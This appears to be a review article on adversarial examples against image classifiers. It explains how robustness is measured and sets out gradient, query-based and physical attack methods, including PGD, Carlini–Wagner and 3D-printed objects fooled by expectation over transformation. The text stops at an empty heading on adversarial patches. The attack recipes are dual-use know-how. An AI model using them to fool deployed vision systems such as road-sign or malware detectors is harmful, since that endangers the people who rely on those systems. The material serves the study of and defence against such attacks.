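# Adversarial examples in image classifiers: from physical-world attacks to the saturation of robustness benchmarks

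## What an adversarial example is and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer stays the same. In images, the change is often too small for a person to notice. A photograph of a cat looks the same as before, but a neural network that labelled it "cat" now labels it "truck". Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently found an effective way to compute such changes in 2013, according to a 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST, the US standards institute. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model's correct answers stay correct when its inputs are changed in this way.

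*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons to study robustness: to defend systems that people have an incentive to attack, to compare machine vision with human vision, and to find rare failures. The paper gives the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, but an adversary who searches for one may find it quickly.

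### From pixels to a label

A digital colour image is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, usually stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers divide these values by 255, so that 0 means fully off and 1 means fully on. An image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, has 32×32 pixels and therefore 32×32×3 = 3,072 values. We write x for an image's list of scaled values.

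The network passes x through a series of layers. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function, most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. At the end there is one score for each class. These scores are the logits, and the class with the highest logit is the label. A function called softmax turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to 1, which researchers treat as probabilities:

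$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a toy classifier with three classes, cat, dog and truck, gives a picture logits of 4, 2 and 1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the label is "cat". The loss is a single number that measures how wrong this output is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Here it is 0.17 if the picture shows a cat and 3.17 if it shows a truck.

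Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights, but an attacker can raise it by changing only the image. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Suppose each number has a magnitude of 0.01. Changing one pixel value by 8/255 in the direction that raises the loss adds only about 0.0003 to it, but changing all 3,072 this way adds about 0.96, as long as the loss keeps rising at the same rate. In the toy example, the loss would rise from 0.17 to 1.13 and the probability of "cat" would fall from 0.84 to 0.32. With three classes, the highest probability must be at least one third, so the classifier would no longer label the image "cat".

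### The formal definition

Let f be the classifier, x an image, y its correct label and δ (delta) the list of changes to the pixel values. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models, define a successful perturbation in a way that comes to this for a size limit ε (epsilon):

$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

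The left-hand condition means that the highest-scoring class is a wrong one. The right-hand condition limits the size of the change to ε, the perturbation budget. The budget has to be small enough that y remains the correct label for every image within it. Otherwise, an attacker could paint a dog over the cat and count the label "dog" as an error. Many papers, but not all, also require that the model classified the original image correctly.

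There are two common ways to turn the definition into a measurement. One fixes the budget and looks for the perturbation that makes the loss as high as possible. The other looks for the smallest perturbation that produces an error:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \ \text{ such that the label is wrong}$$

Carlini and colleagues average either quantity over many images. RobustBench fixes the budget and counts errors.

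### Norms and budgets

The size of δ depends on the norm, the rule for measuring it. Two norms dominate the research on images:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, regardless of how many values change. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, in which many small changes add up. For CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues set the budgets at 8/255 in ℓ∞, which is eight brightness levels up or down, and 0.5 in ℓ2. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 exactly meets the ℓ∞ budget, but the change has an ℓ2 length of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

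| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | Within 8/255 (ℓ∞)? | Within 0.5 (ℓ2)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | yes | no |
| Every value by 2/255 | 0.008 | 0.43 | yes | yes |
| One value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no | yes |

A robust accuracy therefore has little meaning without its norm and budget, and scores under different norms are not comparable.

Neither norm matches human perception well. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large δ in both norms, although a viewer would hardly notice. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance metric is a perfect measure of perceptual similarity. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations under such norms necessary but not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that a model that fails against these perturbations will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker,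 and that even one that resists them may do so. The norms do define a precise problem on which researchers can compare results.

### Threat models

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence. If a defence is said to be robust to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that makes a larger change does not refute that claim. No experiment could fairly refute a claim of robustness with no stated limits.

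*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) expresses the attacker's goal in terms of C(x), the label that the classifier assigns to x. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong label, so that C(x + δ) ≠ y. A targeted attack must produce a specific class y* picked by the attacker, so that C(x + δ) = y*. Targeted attacks are harder, and how much harder depends on the target class, so Carlini and Wagner report results for the easiest wrong class, the hardest one and one chosen at random.

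Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send images to the model and see its outputs. NIST divides black-box attacks by whether the attacker receives confidence scores, which can be used to estimate the gradient, or only the final label. An attacker can also compute a perturbation on a substitute model and try it on the target model. If it works there too, researchers say that it transfers.

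Robustness evaluations can justify assuming white-box access, even though few companies publish their models, by Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Also, a model that withstands every white-box attack within a budget withstands every black-box attack within it, but the reverse does not hold.

Attacks also differ in where the change happens. A digital attacker edits the network's input pixels. A physical attacker alters an object, for instance with printed eyeglass frames or stickers on a road sign, and a camera records it at some distance, angle and light level. The physical attacker does not control each pixel, and the visible change is often far larger than 8/255 in the area it covers. Scores from the digital benchmarks do not apply to such attacks.

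### Datasets and accuracies

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images in ten classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Researchers train on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes, with 600 images per class, and Croce and colleagues use the same budgets for it. ImageNet has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and the ℓ∞ budget for it is 4/255.

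Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change its answer.

The last two figures relate to true robust accuracy, the share of test images on which no permitted perturbation causes an error. Researchers usually cannot compute this quantity. Checking every perturbation is infeasible. Even if pixel values may change only in whole brightness levels, a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 options for each of 3,072 values, or about 10^3,780 candidate images for one photograph. A shortcut that works in every case is also unlikely to exist. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer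 networks, which means that no known method solves all instances in a practical amount of time.

### Upper and lower bounds

An attack that finds a working perturbation for an image proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed attack does not prove robustness, because the search may have missed a perturbation that works. The images on which an attack fails therefore include all the truly robust ones and possibly some others, so the measured score is an upper bound on the model's true robustness. Adding another attack can lower the score but never raise it. A badly chosen step size or too few steps can make a weak model look strong.

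Proofs give a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. In *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, Li, Xie and Li (2020) describe the task as minimising the correct class's lead over each wrong class across all inputs within the budget. If the smallest possible lead is positive against every wrong class, no attack within the budget can succeed, including attacks not yet invented. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) contrasts this guarantee with empirical scores, which cover only a fixed set of attacks.

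Exact minimisation takes too long for networks of ordinary size. Most verifiers compute a cautious estimate instead, one that is certain to lie at or below the true minimum. When this estimate comes out negative, the image may be vulnerable, or the estimate may simply be too loose. Certified accuracy counts the image as a failure either way, which makes it a lower bound. (Some methods rely on random sampling, and their guarantees hold with a stated probability such as 99.9%.) The four figures then stand in a fixed order, given a valid certificate:

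$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{true robust} \;\le\; \text{robust under attack} \;\le\; \text{clean}$$

The last step holds because leaving the image alone is also within the budget.

In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) report both bounds for one CIFAR-10 model with 81.1% clean accuracy. They attacked it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that serves as the standard test.

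| ℓ2 budget | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Neither broken nor proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2% |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4% |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2% |

At the largest budget, the true robust accuracy is between 40.4% and 62.6%. For more than a fifth of the test images, AutoAttack found no adversarial example, but the certificate does not prove that none exists.

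The bounds can also nearly meet. Lai and colleagues quote earlier results for interval bound propagation, a method that tracks the range of values each part of the network can take when the pixels vary within the budget. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a model trained with this method had a certified accuracy of 35.3% and an accuracy under attack of 35.4%. However, it classified only 48.9% of unmodified images correctly. For models not trained for certification, the lower bound is often too far below the true value to be useful. Croce and colleagues give this as their reason for ranking models by the upper bound alone.

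### Two meanings of a saturated benchmark

People call a benchmark saturated when its scores are close to the maximum, and also when they have stopped rising well short of it. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is saturated in the first sense, since published error rates fell from 21.1% in 2010 to 0.5% in 2021. On the same images, the three best models that Croce and colleagues list from that period had robust accuracies between 64.6% and 66.6% at 8/255, so they still failed on about a third of the test images. If scores rise more and more slowly from such a level, the benchmark may be saturating in the second sense while the problem stays unsolved.

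*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 text benchmarks for language models, distinguishes saturation from stagnation. A benchmark is saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and near its ceiling, and stagnant when they are indistinguishable but not near the ceiling. Stagnation may end when someone finds a better method, but it may also come from noise or from flaws in the benchmark. The paper acknowledges that the two conditions are hard to tell apart in practice, because good estimates of the noise and the ceiling are rare.

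Both difficulties apply to image robustness. On 10,000 test images, a score of 70% has a sampling error of about 0.46 percentage points, so a lead of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence that one model is better in general. The highest achievable score may also be below 100%, if some images within the budget no longer clearly show their original class. In the debate over RobustBench scores, "saturation" of robust accuracy always has the weaker sense, meaning that gains have shrunk while scores remain far from 100%.

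### What each kind of evidence can show

A digital experiment that finds one working perturbation proves that a model fails at that budget, but not that the perturbation would still work after being printed and photographed. Physical experiments test this, but only for the distances, angles and lighting that the researchers tried. Tests of commercial products show whether a system in actual use fails, though outsiders who cannot inspect the model often cannot tell why. Theory explains why small changes work under stated assumptions, which are hard to check against real photographs and networks. Training experiments measure how much a new method raises robust accuracy, though every such score is an upper bound. When researchers re-evaluate a defence, a successful attack permanently refutes its claim, but a failed attack does not prove it. A proof of robustness is conclusive, but only for one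 model, one image and one budget. Standardised testing makes models comparable by running the same attacks on all of them, but it is least reliable for defences against which those attacks happen to work badly. Tests on people check the definition's assumption that the correct label stays the same, and they give some idea of how high a score could go.

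## Experiments on digital images: how the perturbations are found

Spam filters were among the first classifiers that people attacked by changing the input. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) traces this research to papers on spam from 2004 and 2005, years before anyone tried it on deep networks. Spammers disguised the words that gave them away or added words common in legitimate email. The early research dealt mostly with linear classifiers, which give each word a weight and add up the weights. These classifiers are easy to attack because the best word to change is the one with the largest weight, whatever else the message contains.

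Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, extended the idea to any classifier with a usable gradient. They considered a classifier that computes a score g(x), which is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious input x⁰ and looks for

$$\min_x\ g(x) \quad\text{such that}\quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

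where d measures how much the attacker has changed. The algorithm takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score. If the new input is too far from x⁰, the algorithm moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. It repeats this until the score stops falling. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in 28×28 grey pixels, the attack made a classifier read a "3" as a "7", although the altered image only weakly resembled a 7.

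Their main experiment was on a detector of malicious PDF files that counted keywords in each file. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removing content might break the file. With the detector's false-alarm rate set at 0.5%, adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear classifier. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker had no access to the detector and instead targeted a substitute trained on 100 files that the real detector had labelled.

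Biggio and colleagues at first found neural networks much harder to evade, because their search stopped almost at once in flat regions of the networks' scores, where the gradient was close to zero. When they added a term to the objective that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones, evasion became much easier, which showed that the first search had missed files that could fool the networks. Researchers later named this problem gradient masking, and it misled many people who tested defences for images.

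### The smallest change that works

In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images that fool deep networks. They picked a wrong label l for an image x and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network output l. Solving this exactly is hard, so they solved an easier problem in its place:

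$$\min_r\ c\,|r| + L\big(f(x+r),\, l\big) \quad\text{such that}\quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

The first term penalises large changes, and the second gets smaller as the classifier becomes more confident in the label l. The constraint keeps all m pixel values valid. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and Szegedy and colleagues tried different values to find the smallest successful change. They used L-BFGS, a general optimisation method that estimates the curvature of a function from successive gradients.

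The method found an adversarial example for every image tested. On AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet, it altered a series of correctly classified pictures so that the network labeled them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples, measured as the root mean square change per pixel value, was 0.0065, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness levels.

Random changes did far less harm than computed ones. One small MNIST network misclassified every image after a computed distortion of 0.058, but random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on the same images. Even with noise of size 1, which made the digits hardly readable, the network still classified about half of the images correctly. The networks were therefore fragile to small changes in particular directions, which random sampling rarely finds.

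### One step along the gradient

L-BFGS was too slow to attack large numbers of images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step, which they called the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),\,y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each number in the gradient ∇ₓL, and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other change within the ℓ∞ budget would raise it more. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that ordinary networks are close enough to linear for this to work.

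On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range, the attack made a simple linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of the images. A deeper network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Changes of this size are easy to see, but MNIST digits are nearly black and white and people can still read them. The attack also changed the label of an ImageNet photograph with an ε equivalent to a single brightness level.

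The method needs only one gradient, but it can miss adversarial examples when the loss is nonlinear within the perturbation budget. This matters most when the attacker wants the classifier to output a particular wrong class. Carlini and Wagner tested the method on Inception v3, an ImageNet network, and searched over ε for each image. It produced a randomly chosen target class for only 2% of the images.

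### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, went back to looking for the smallest perturbation, but with a faster method. They started from a linear classifier with two classes, f(x) = w·x + b, whose label depends on the sign of f. The boundary between the classes is the set of points where f is zero, and the shortest way to reach it is a straight line at right angles to it:

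$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

Suppose an image has two pixels, the weights are (3, 4) and f(x) is 0.5. The squared length of the weights is 25, so r = −0.02 × (3, 4) = (−0.06, −0.08). Adding r to the image lowers f from 0.5 to 0, and the ℓ2 length of r is 0.1.

DeepFool treats a neural network as linear around the current image and estimates the distance to the boundary with every other class. It moves the image to the nearest estimated boundary, computes new gradients there and repeats until the label changes. The result often lands exactly on the boundary, so DeepFool slightly enlarges the total perturbation (by 2% in the original experiments) to push the image across. The method takes no target class, and the perturbation it finds may not be the smallest possible.

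The table gives the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation relative to the size of the image. The results for the fast gradient sign method use the smallest ε that fooled the network on 90% of the images.

| Network and dataset | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 12% | 2.4% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 13% | 3.9% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19% | 4.7% | not reported |

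Comparing DeepFool with fast gradient sign is somewhat unfair, because fast gradient sign changes every pixel by the same amount and the table measures ℓ2 size. L-BFGS is a fairer comparison, and DeepFool's main advantage over it was speed. On the first network, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, while L-BFGS took more than 50.

### The Carlini–Wagner objective

Carlini and Wagner kept the form of Szegedy's problem but changed the part that measures success. For a target class t, their ℓ2 attack solves

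$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

where Z stands for the logits. The inner difference is the lead of the strongest other class over the target. In the earlier toy example, with logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck, an attacker aiming for "truck" starts with a difference of 3 and has to bring it down to zero. The constant κ (kappa) sets how far to go beyond that. With κ = 0 the attack stops gaining as soon as "truck" draws level, and with κ = 5 it keeps gaining until "truck" leads by 5.

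Carlini and Wagner chose this objective after comparing seven candidates, the best of which gave perturbations about a third the size of those from the worst. Cross-entropy worked poorly because its average gradient rose from about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image to about 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search was therefore far too large near the end, when the search needed to keep the perturbation small. Logits change almost linearly between the two images, so one value of c can work throughout.

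The attack also has to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner wrote each new value as ½(tanh w + 1), which lies in that range for any w, and searched over w. They ran 20 rounds of binary search for c, each with up to 10,000 gradient steps. This made the attack 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier ones, but no image took more than a few minutes.

It succeeded on every image they tried. The table shows the average perturbations for an undefended CIFAR-10 network, with the benchmark budgets for comparison.

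| Norm | Easiest wrong class | Random wrong class | Hardest wrong class | Benchmark budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.031 |

In ℓ∞, reaching even the hardest class took an average change of about five brightness levels, within the budget of eight. The figures for the easiest class are a little too low because the network already misclassified about 20% of the images, which needed no change. DeepFool's average ℓ2 perturbation on the same network was 0.85, five times as large. A third version of the attack, which changed as few pixels as possible, needed an average of 13 of the 1,024 pixels to reach a random class.

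These results show that an ordinary network fails almost completely under changes that a viewer would hardly notice. The attacks also depend on exact control of the image file. Some of the perturbations were so small that rounding the pixels to whole brightness levels could undo them, and Carlini and Wagner had to adjust individual pixel values after rounding to restore the effect. An attacker who can only put an object in front of a camera does not have this control.

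### Projected gradient descent

The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation, but a benchmark with a fixed budget needs the most damaging one within that budget. The usual tool for this is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Kurakin and colleagues had already improved on the fast gradient sign method by taking several small steps instead of one large one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added a random starting point and studied how reliable the result was. Each step of the attack is

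$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^k + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^k),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves the image to the nearest permitted one. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection simply clips each value to within ε of the original, and also to the valid range of brightness. It resembles the correction step that Biggio and colleagues used.

With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, each pixel value can end up at most 8 brightness levels from its original and moves 2 levels per step. The attack first shifts every value by a random amount within this limit. The table shows the next step for four invented pixel values.

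| Original | After random start | Gradient | After the step | Permitted range | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 125 | +0.004 | 127 | 112 to 128 | 127 |
| 60 | 67 | +0.020 | 69 | 52 to 68 | 68 |
| 200 | 193 | +0.001 | 195 | 192 to 208 | 195 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.013 | −1 | 0 to 11 | 0 |

The second value goes one level past the budget, so the projection brings it back to 68. The fourth is still within 8 levels of its original but has fallen below 0, the darkest a pixel can be, so it is set to 0. The third started below its original and now moves up because the gradient there is positive. The attack then computes the gradient at the new image and repeats the process.

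Repeating the step can lower accuracy much further on networks that resist a single step. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network they had trained on attacked images. It correctly classified 87.3% of unmodified images and 56.1% of images perturbed by the single-step fast gradient sign method. Seven PGD steps lowered accuracy to 50.0%, and twenty lowered it to 45.8%. Testing with only the single-step attack would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

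The random start addresses the risk that a search following the gradient uphill can end at a local maximum, where every small step lowers the loss although a higher point exists elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended in many different places, but their final losses were close together, which led the team to conjecture that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

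That evidence covers only a few images and networks and is not a proof, and restarts still mattered in their own results. On an MNIST network, accuracy fell from 93.2% with one 40-step attack run to 90.4% with twenty such runs, because the attack on an image succeeds if any of the twenty runs does. Adding more steps to each of the twenty runs lowered accuracy to 89.3%.

Software is another source of error. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks and their implementations, notes that researchers often test each new attack in a different set-up, which makes biased comparisons more likely. Its follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), warns against using off-the-shelf implementations without checking that they work correctly.

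### One perturbation for many images

All of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli and others looked for a single perturbation v that works on most images. Their algorithm starts with v at zero and goes through a set of training images. Whenever adding v to an image fails to change its label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would, adds it to v, and projects v back into the budget. It stops when v changes the labels of a large enough share of the set.

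The fooling ratio is the share of images whose predicted label changes when a perturbation is added. Universal perturbations under an ℓ∞ limit fooled both CaffeNet and VGG-F on more than 90% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The ratio differs slightly from an error rate because it also counts label changes on images the network had already misclassified.

The algorithm does not need many images. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that 2,000 training images were enough for a fooling ratio of about 50% on ImageNet models. A different method in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) reached 56% with 16 images. By comparison, random perturbations fooled ImageNet networks on 8–10% of images in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019). An attacker with a universal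 perturbation does not need to know in advance which image the network will classify.

### Transfer to other models

Szegedy and colleagues also tested how well their perturbations transfer between networks. They trained separate networks on two halves of the MNIST training images, then perturbed test images just enough to make one network misclassify all of them. A network trained on the other half misclassified only 5.9% of these images, against 2.4% of images with random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size caused only 2.7%. Transfer therefore depends heavily on the size of the perturbation, and the smallest one that fools the first network may work poorly against a second.

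Transfer also allows attacks on models that have no gradient, such as decision trees, which classify an input by a series of yes-or-no tests. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field by Biggio and Roli, notes that an attacker can train a differentiable substitute and compute the attack on it.

The success of a transfer attack also depends on the choice of substitute. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images, and it classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell only to 86.0% under PGD attacks computed on an ordinarily trained copy, but to 64.2% when the copy had also been trained on attacked images, and to 50.0% when the attacks were computed on the network itself. A transfer attack may therefore fail only because the substitute was unsuitable.

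### Attacks that query the model

An attacker who can send images to the target and see its outputs does not need a substitute. A score-based attack estimates the gradient from the model's confidence scores. The simplest way is to raise one pixel value by a small amount h, lower it by the same amount, and compare the two losses:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

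Here eᵢ means a change to value i alone. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so one full estimate takes 6,144 queries, and an attack needs several estimates. For a 299×299 ImageNet photograph, one estimate takes over 500,000 queries. Practical attacks save queries by changing many pixels at once in random patterns and keeping the changes that help. They typically need hundreds to several thousand queries per image.

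In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the final label, which usually stays the same after a small change and so gives no gradient to estimate. The attacker starts from an image that the model labels differently from the original, such as a picture of something else. Blending the two images, the attacker finds where the label changes by repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the change. Ten queries locate this boundary to within about a thousandth of the starting distance. The attacker then tries small moves along the boundary that bring the image closer to the original. Reaching a small perturbation typically takes thousands to tens of thousands of queries. A service can hinder both score-based and decision-based attacks by limiting queries or charging for them.

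### Newer architectures

Most of the experiments above used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Vision transformers instead cut the image into squares and learn how the squares relate to one another. Two papers from 2025 suggest that they are also vulnerable to adversarial examples.

*Vision Transformers* (2025) found that adversarial patches designed to fool convolutional object detectors also worked against transformer classifiers. These patches are visible patterns that cover part of an image. The study did not compare them with random patches, so some of the effect may have come simply from covering part of the image.

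*Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) gives stronger evidence for attackers with full access to the network. Its best attack made the transformer ViT-B output a chosen wrong class in 85.5% of cases and ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, in 94.7%. Images made to fool ViT-B transferred very poorly, producing the chosen class in at most 1.4% of cases on five other undefended networks. The attack generates new pictures of the same subject instead of adding a small perturbation, so its success rates are not comparable with those of attacks that keep pixel changes within a fixed limit.

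## Laboratory experiments with printed and worn objects

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list the difficulties of making a perturbation work on a physical object. The camera's distance and angle vary, as do the light and the weather. Printers reproduce some colours badly and others not at all, and cameras may fail to pick up very small changes. The attacker can alter only the object, whereas most digital attacks also change the background, which for a road sign varies from one view to the next.

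### Photographed printouts

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether ordinary digital perturbations still work after being printed and photographed with a phone. They perturbed ImageNet photographs using full access to the Inception v3 network and printed the results next to unaltered copies on an office printer. They photographed the pages by hand, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight ahead. Software used QR codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photo and cut out the pictures, which the network then classified.

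Each combination of attack and budget used 102 randomly chosen images. The destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial examples that the network classifies correctly after they are printed and photographed. The "least likely class" attack changes an image in small steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability.

| Attack | ε | Accuracy, unaltered photos | Accuracy, attacked files | Accuracy, attacked photos | Destruction rate |
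|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 16/255 | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Repeated small steps | 16/255 | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least likely class | 16/255 | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
| Fast gradient sign | 2/255 | 65.7% | 35.3% | 54.5% | 61.1% |
| Least likely class | 2/255 | 71.6% | 20.6% | 68.6% | 82.1% |

At 16/255, the most damaging attack on the image files was the least damaging once the images were photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks find subtler patterns, which depend on exact pixel values and are easier to destroy. In separate digital tests on 1,000 images, changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast gradient sign examples. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more, up to 80–90% of the examples from iterative attacks.

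With 102 images, each accuracy has a sampling error of up to five percentage points. The 43-point gap between unaltered and attacked photos in the top row is therefore clear evidence that the attack worked, but the 3-point gap in the bottom row could be due to sampling error. The test also used easy camera angles. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that these printouts seem to work only with small variations in lighting, distance and angle.

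For *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), researchers printed six ImageNet pictures with perturbation budgets of 2/255 to 16/255 and took 113 photos of them with an iPhone. Unlike in earlier work, printing destroyed even the perturbations from the single-step fast gradient sign method, as well as those from PGD, and the network classified the photographed pictures correctly. When the researchers changed the attacks to use the network's predictions on physical images, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. Six pictures are too few to establish a general success rate, but the experiment suggests that small perturbations can survive printing if the attacker takes the printer into account.

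### Expectation over transformation

Kurakin and colleagues did nothing to prepare their perturbations for the camera. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, included the camera in the search itself. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for one altered object that works on average over many simulated views:

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^*\mid t(x')\big)\;-\;\lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\|_2\Big]$$

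Here x is the original and x′ the altered version. T is the range of conditions the attacker expects, and t is one set of conditions drawn from T, such as a rotation of ten degrees in dim light. P is the probability that the network gives to the target class y* when it receives the picture t(x′). The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over all draws of t. The last term measures how different the two versions look under the same conditions, using LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see. The constant λ (lambda) sets the penalty for visible changes.

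Suppose there are only three views. One perturbation gives the target class a probability of 0.99 from the front but 0.01 from either side, and a second gives it 0.6 from all three. The average log-probability is −3.07 for the first and −0.51 for the second, so EOT favours the second if both are equally visible.

The algorithm draws new conditions at each gradient step and averages the results. For a solid object, x is the pattern of colours on its surface, and t produces a picture of the object in a particular pose. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel in the picture is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the algorithm can calculate how a change to the surface affects the network's output. For printed objects, Athalye and colleagues also simulated camera noise, brightness between half and twice the normal level, and errors in the printer's colours.

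They attacked Inception v3 with randomly chosen target classes, first in simulation and then with two 3D-printed objects.

| Test | Examples | Views of each | Classified as target | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat images, simulated | 1,000 | 1,000 | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| Solid objects, simulated | 200 | 100 | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle, target "rifle" | 1 | 100 | 82% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, target "espresso" | 1 | 100 | 59% | 10% |

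The network classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. When it did not label the altered turtle "rifle", it often assigned a related class, such as "revolver" or "holster".

The turtle fooled the network from many sides, but EOT gives no guarantee outside the chosen range of conditions. The simulated camera distance for these objects varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2, whereas a car's distance from a road sign changes by a factor of eight as it approaches from 40 feet to 5 feet. A wider range generally requires a larger perturbation, and if the range is too wide, no perturbation works.

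### The adversarial patch

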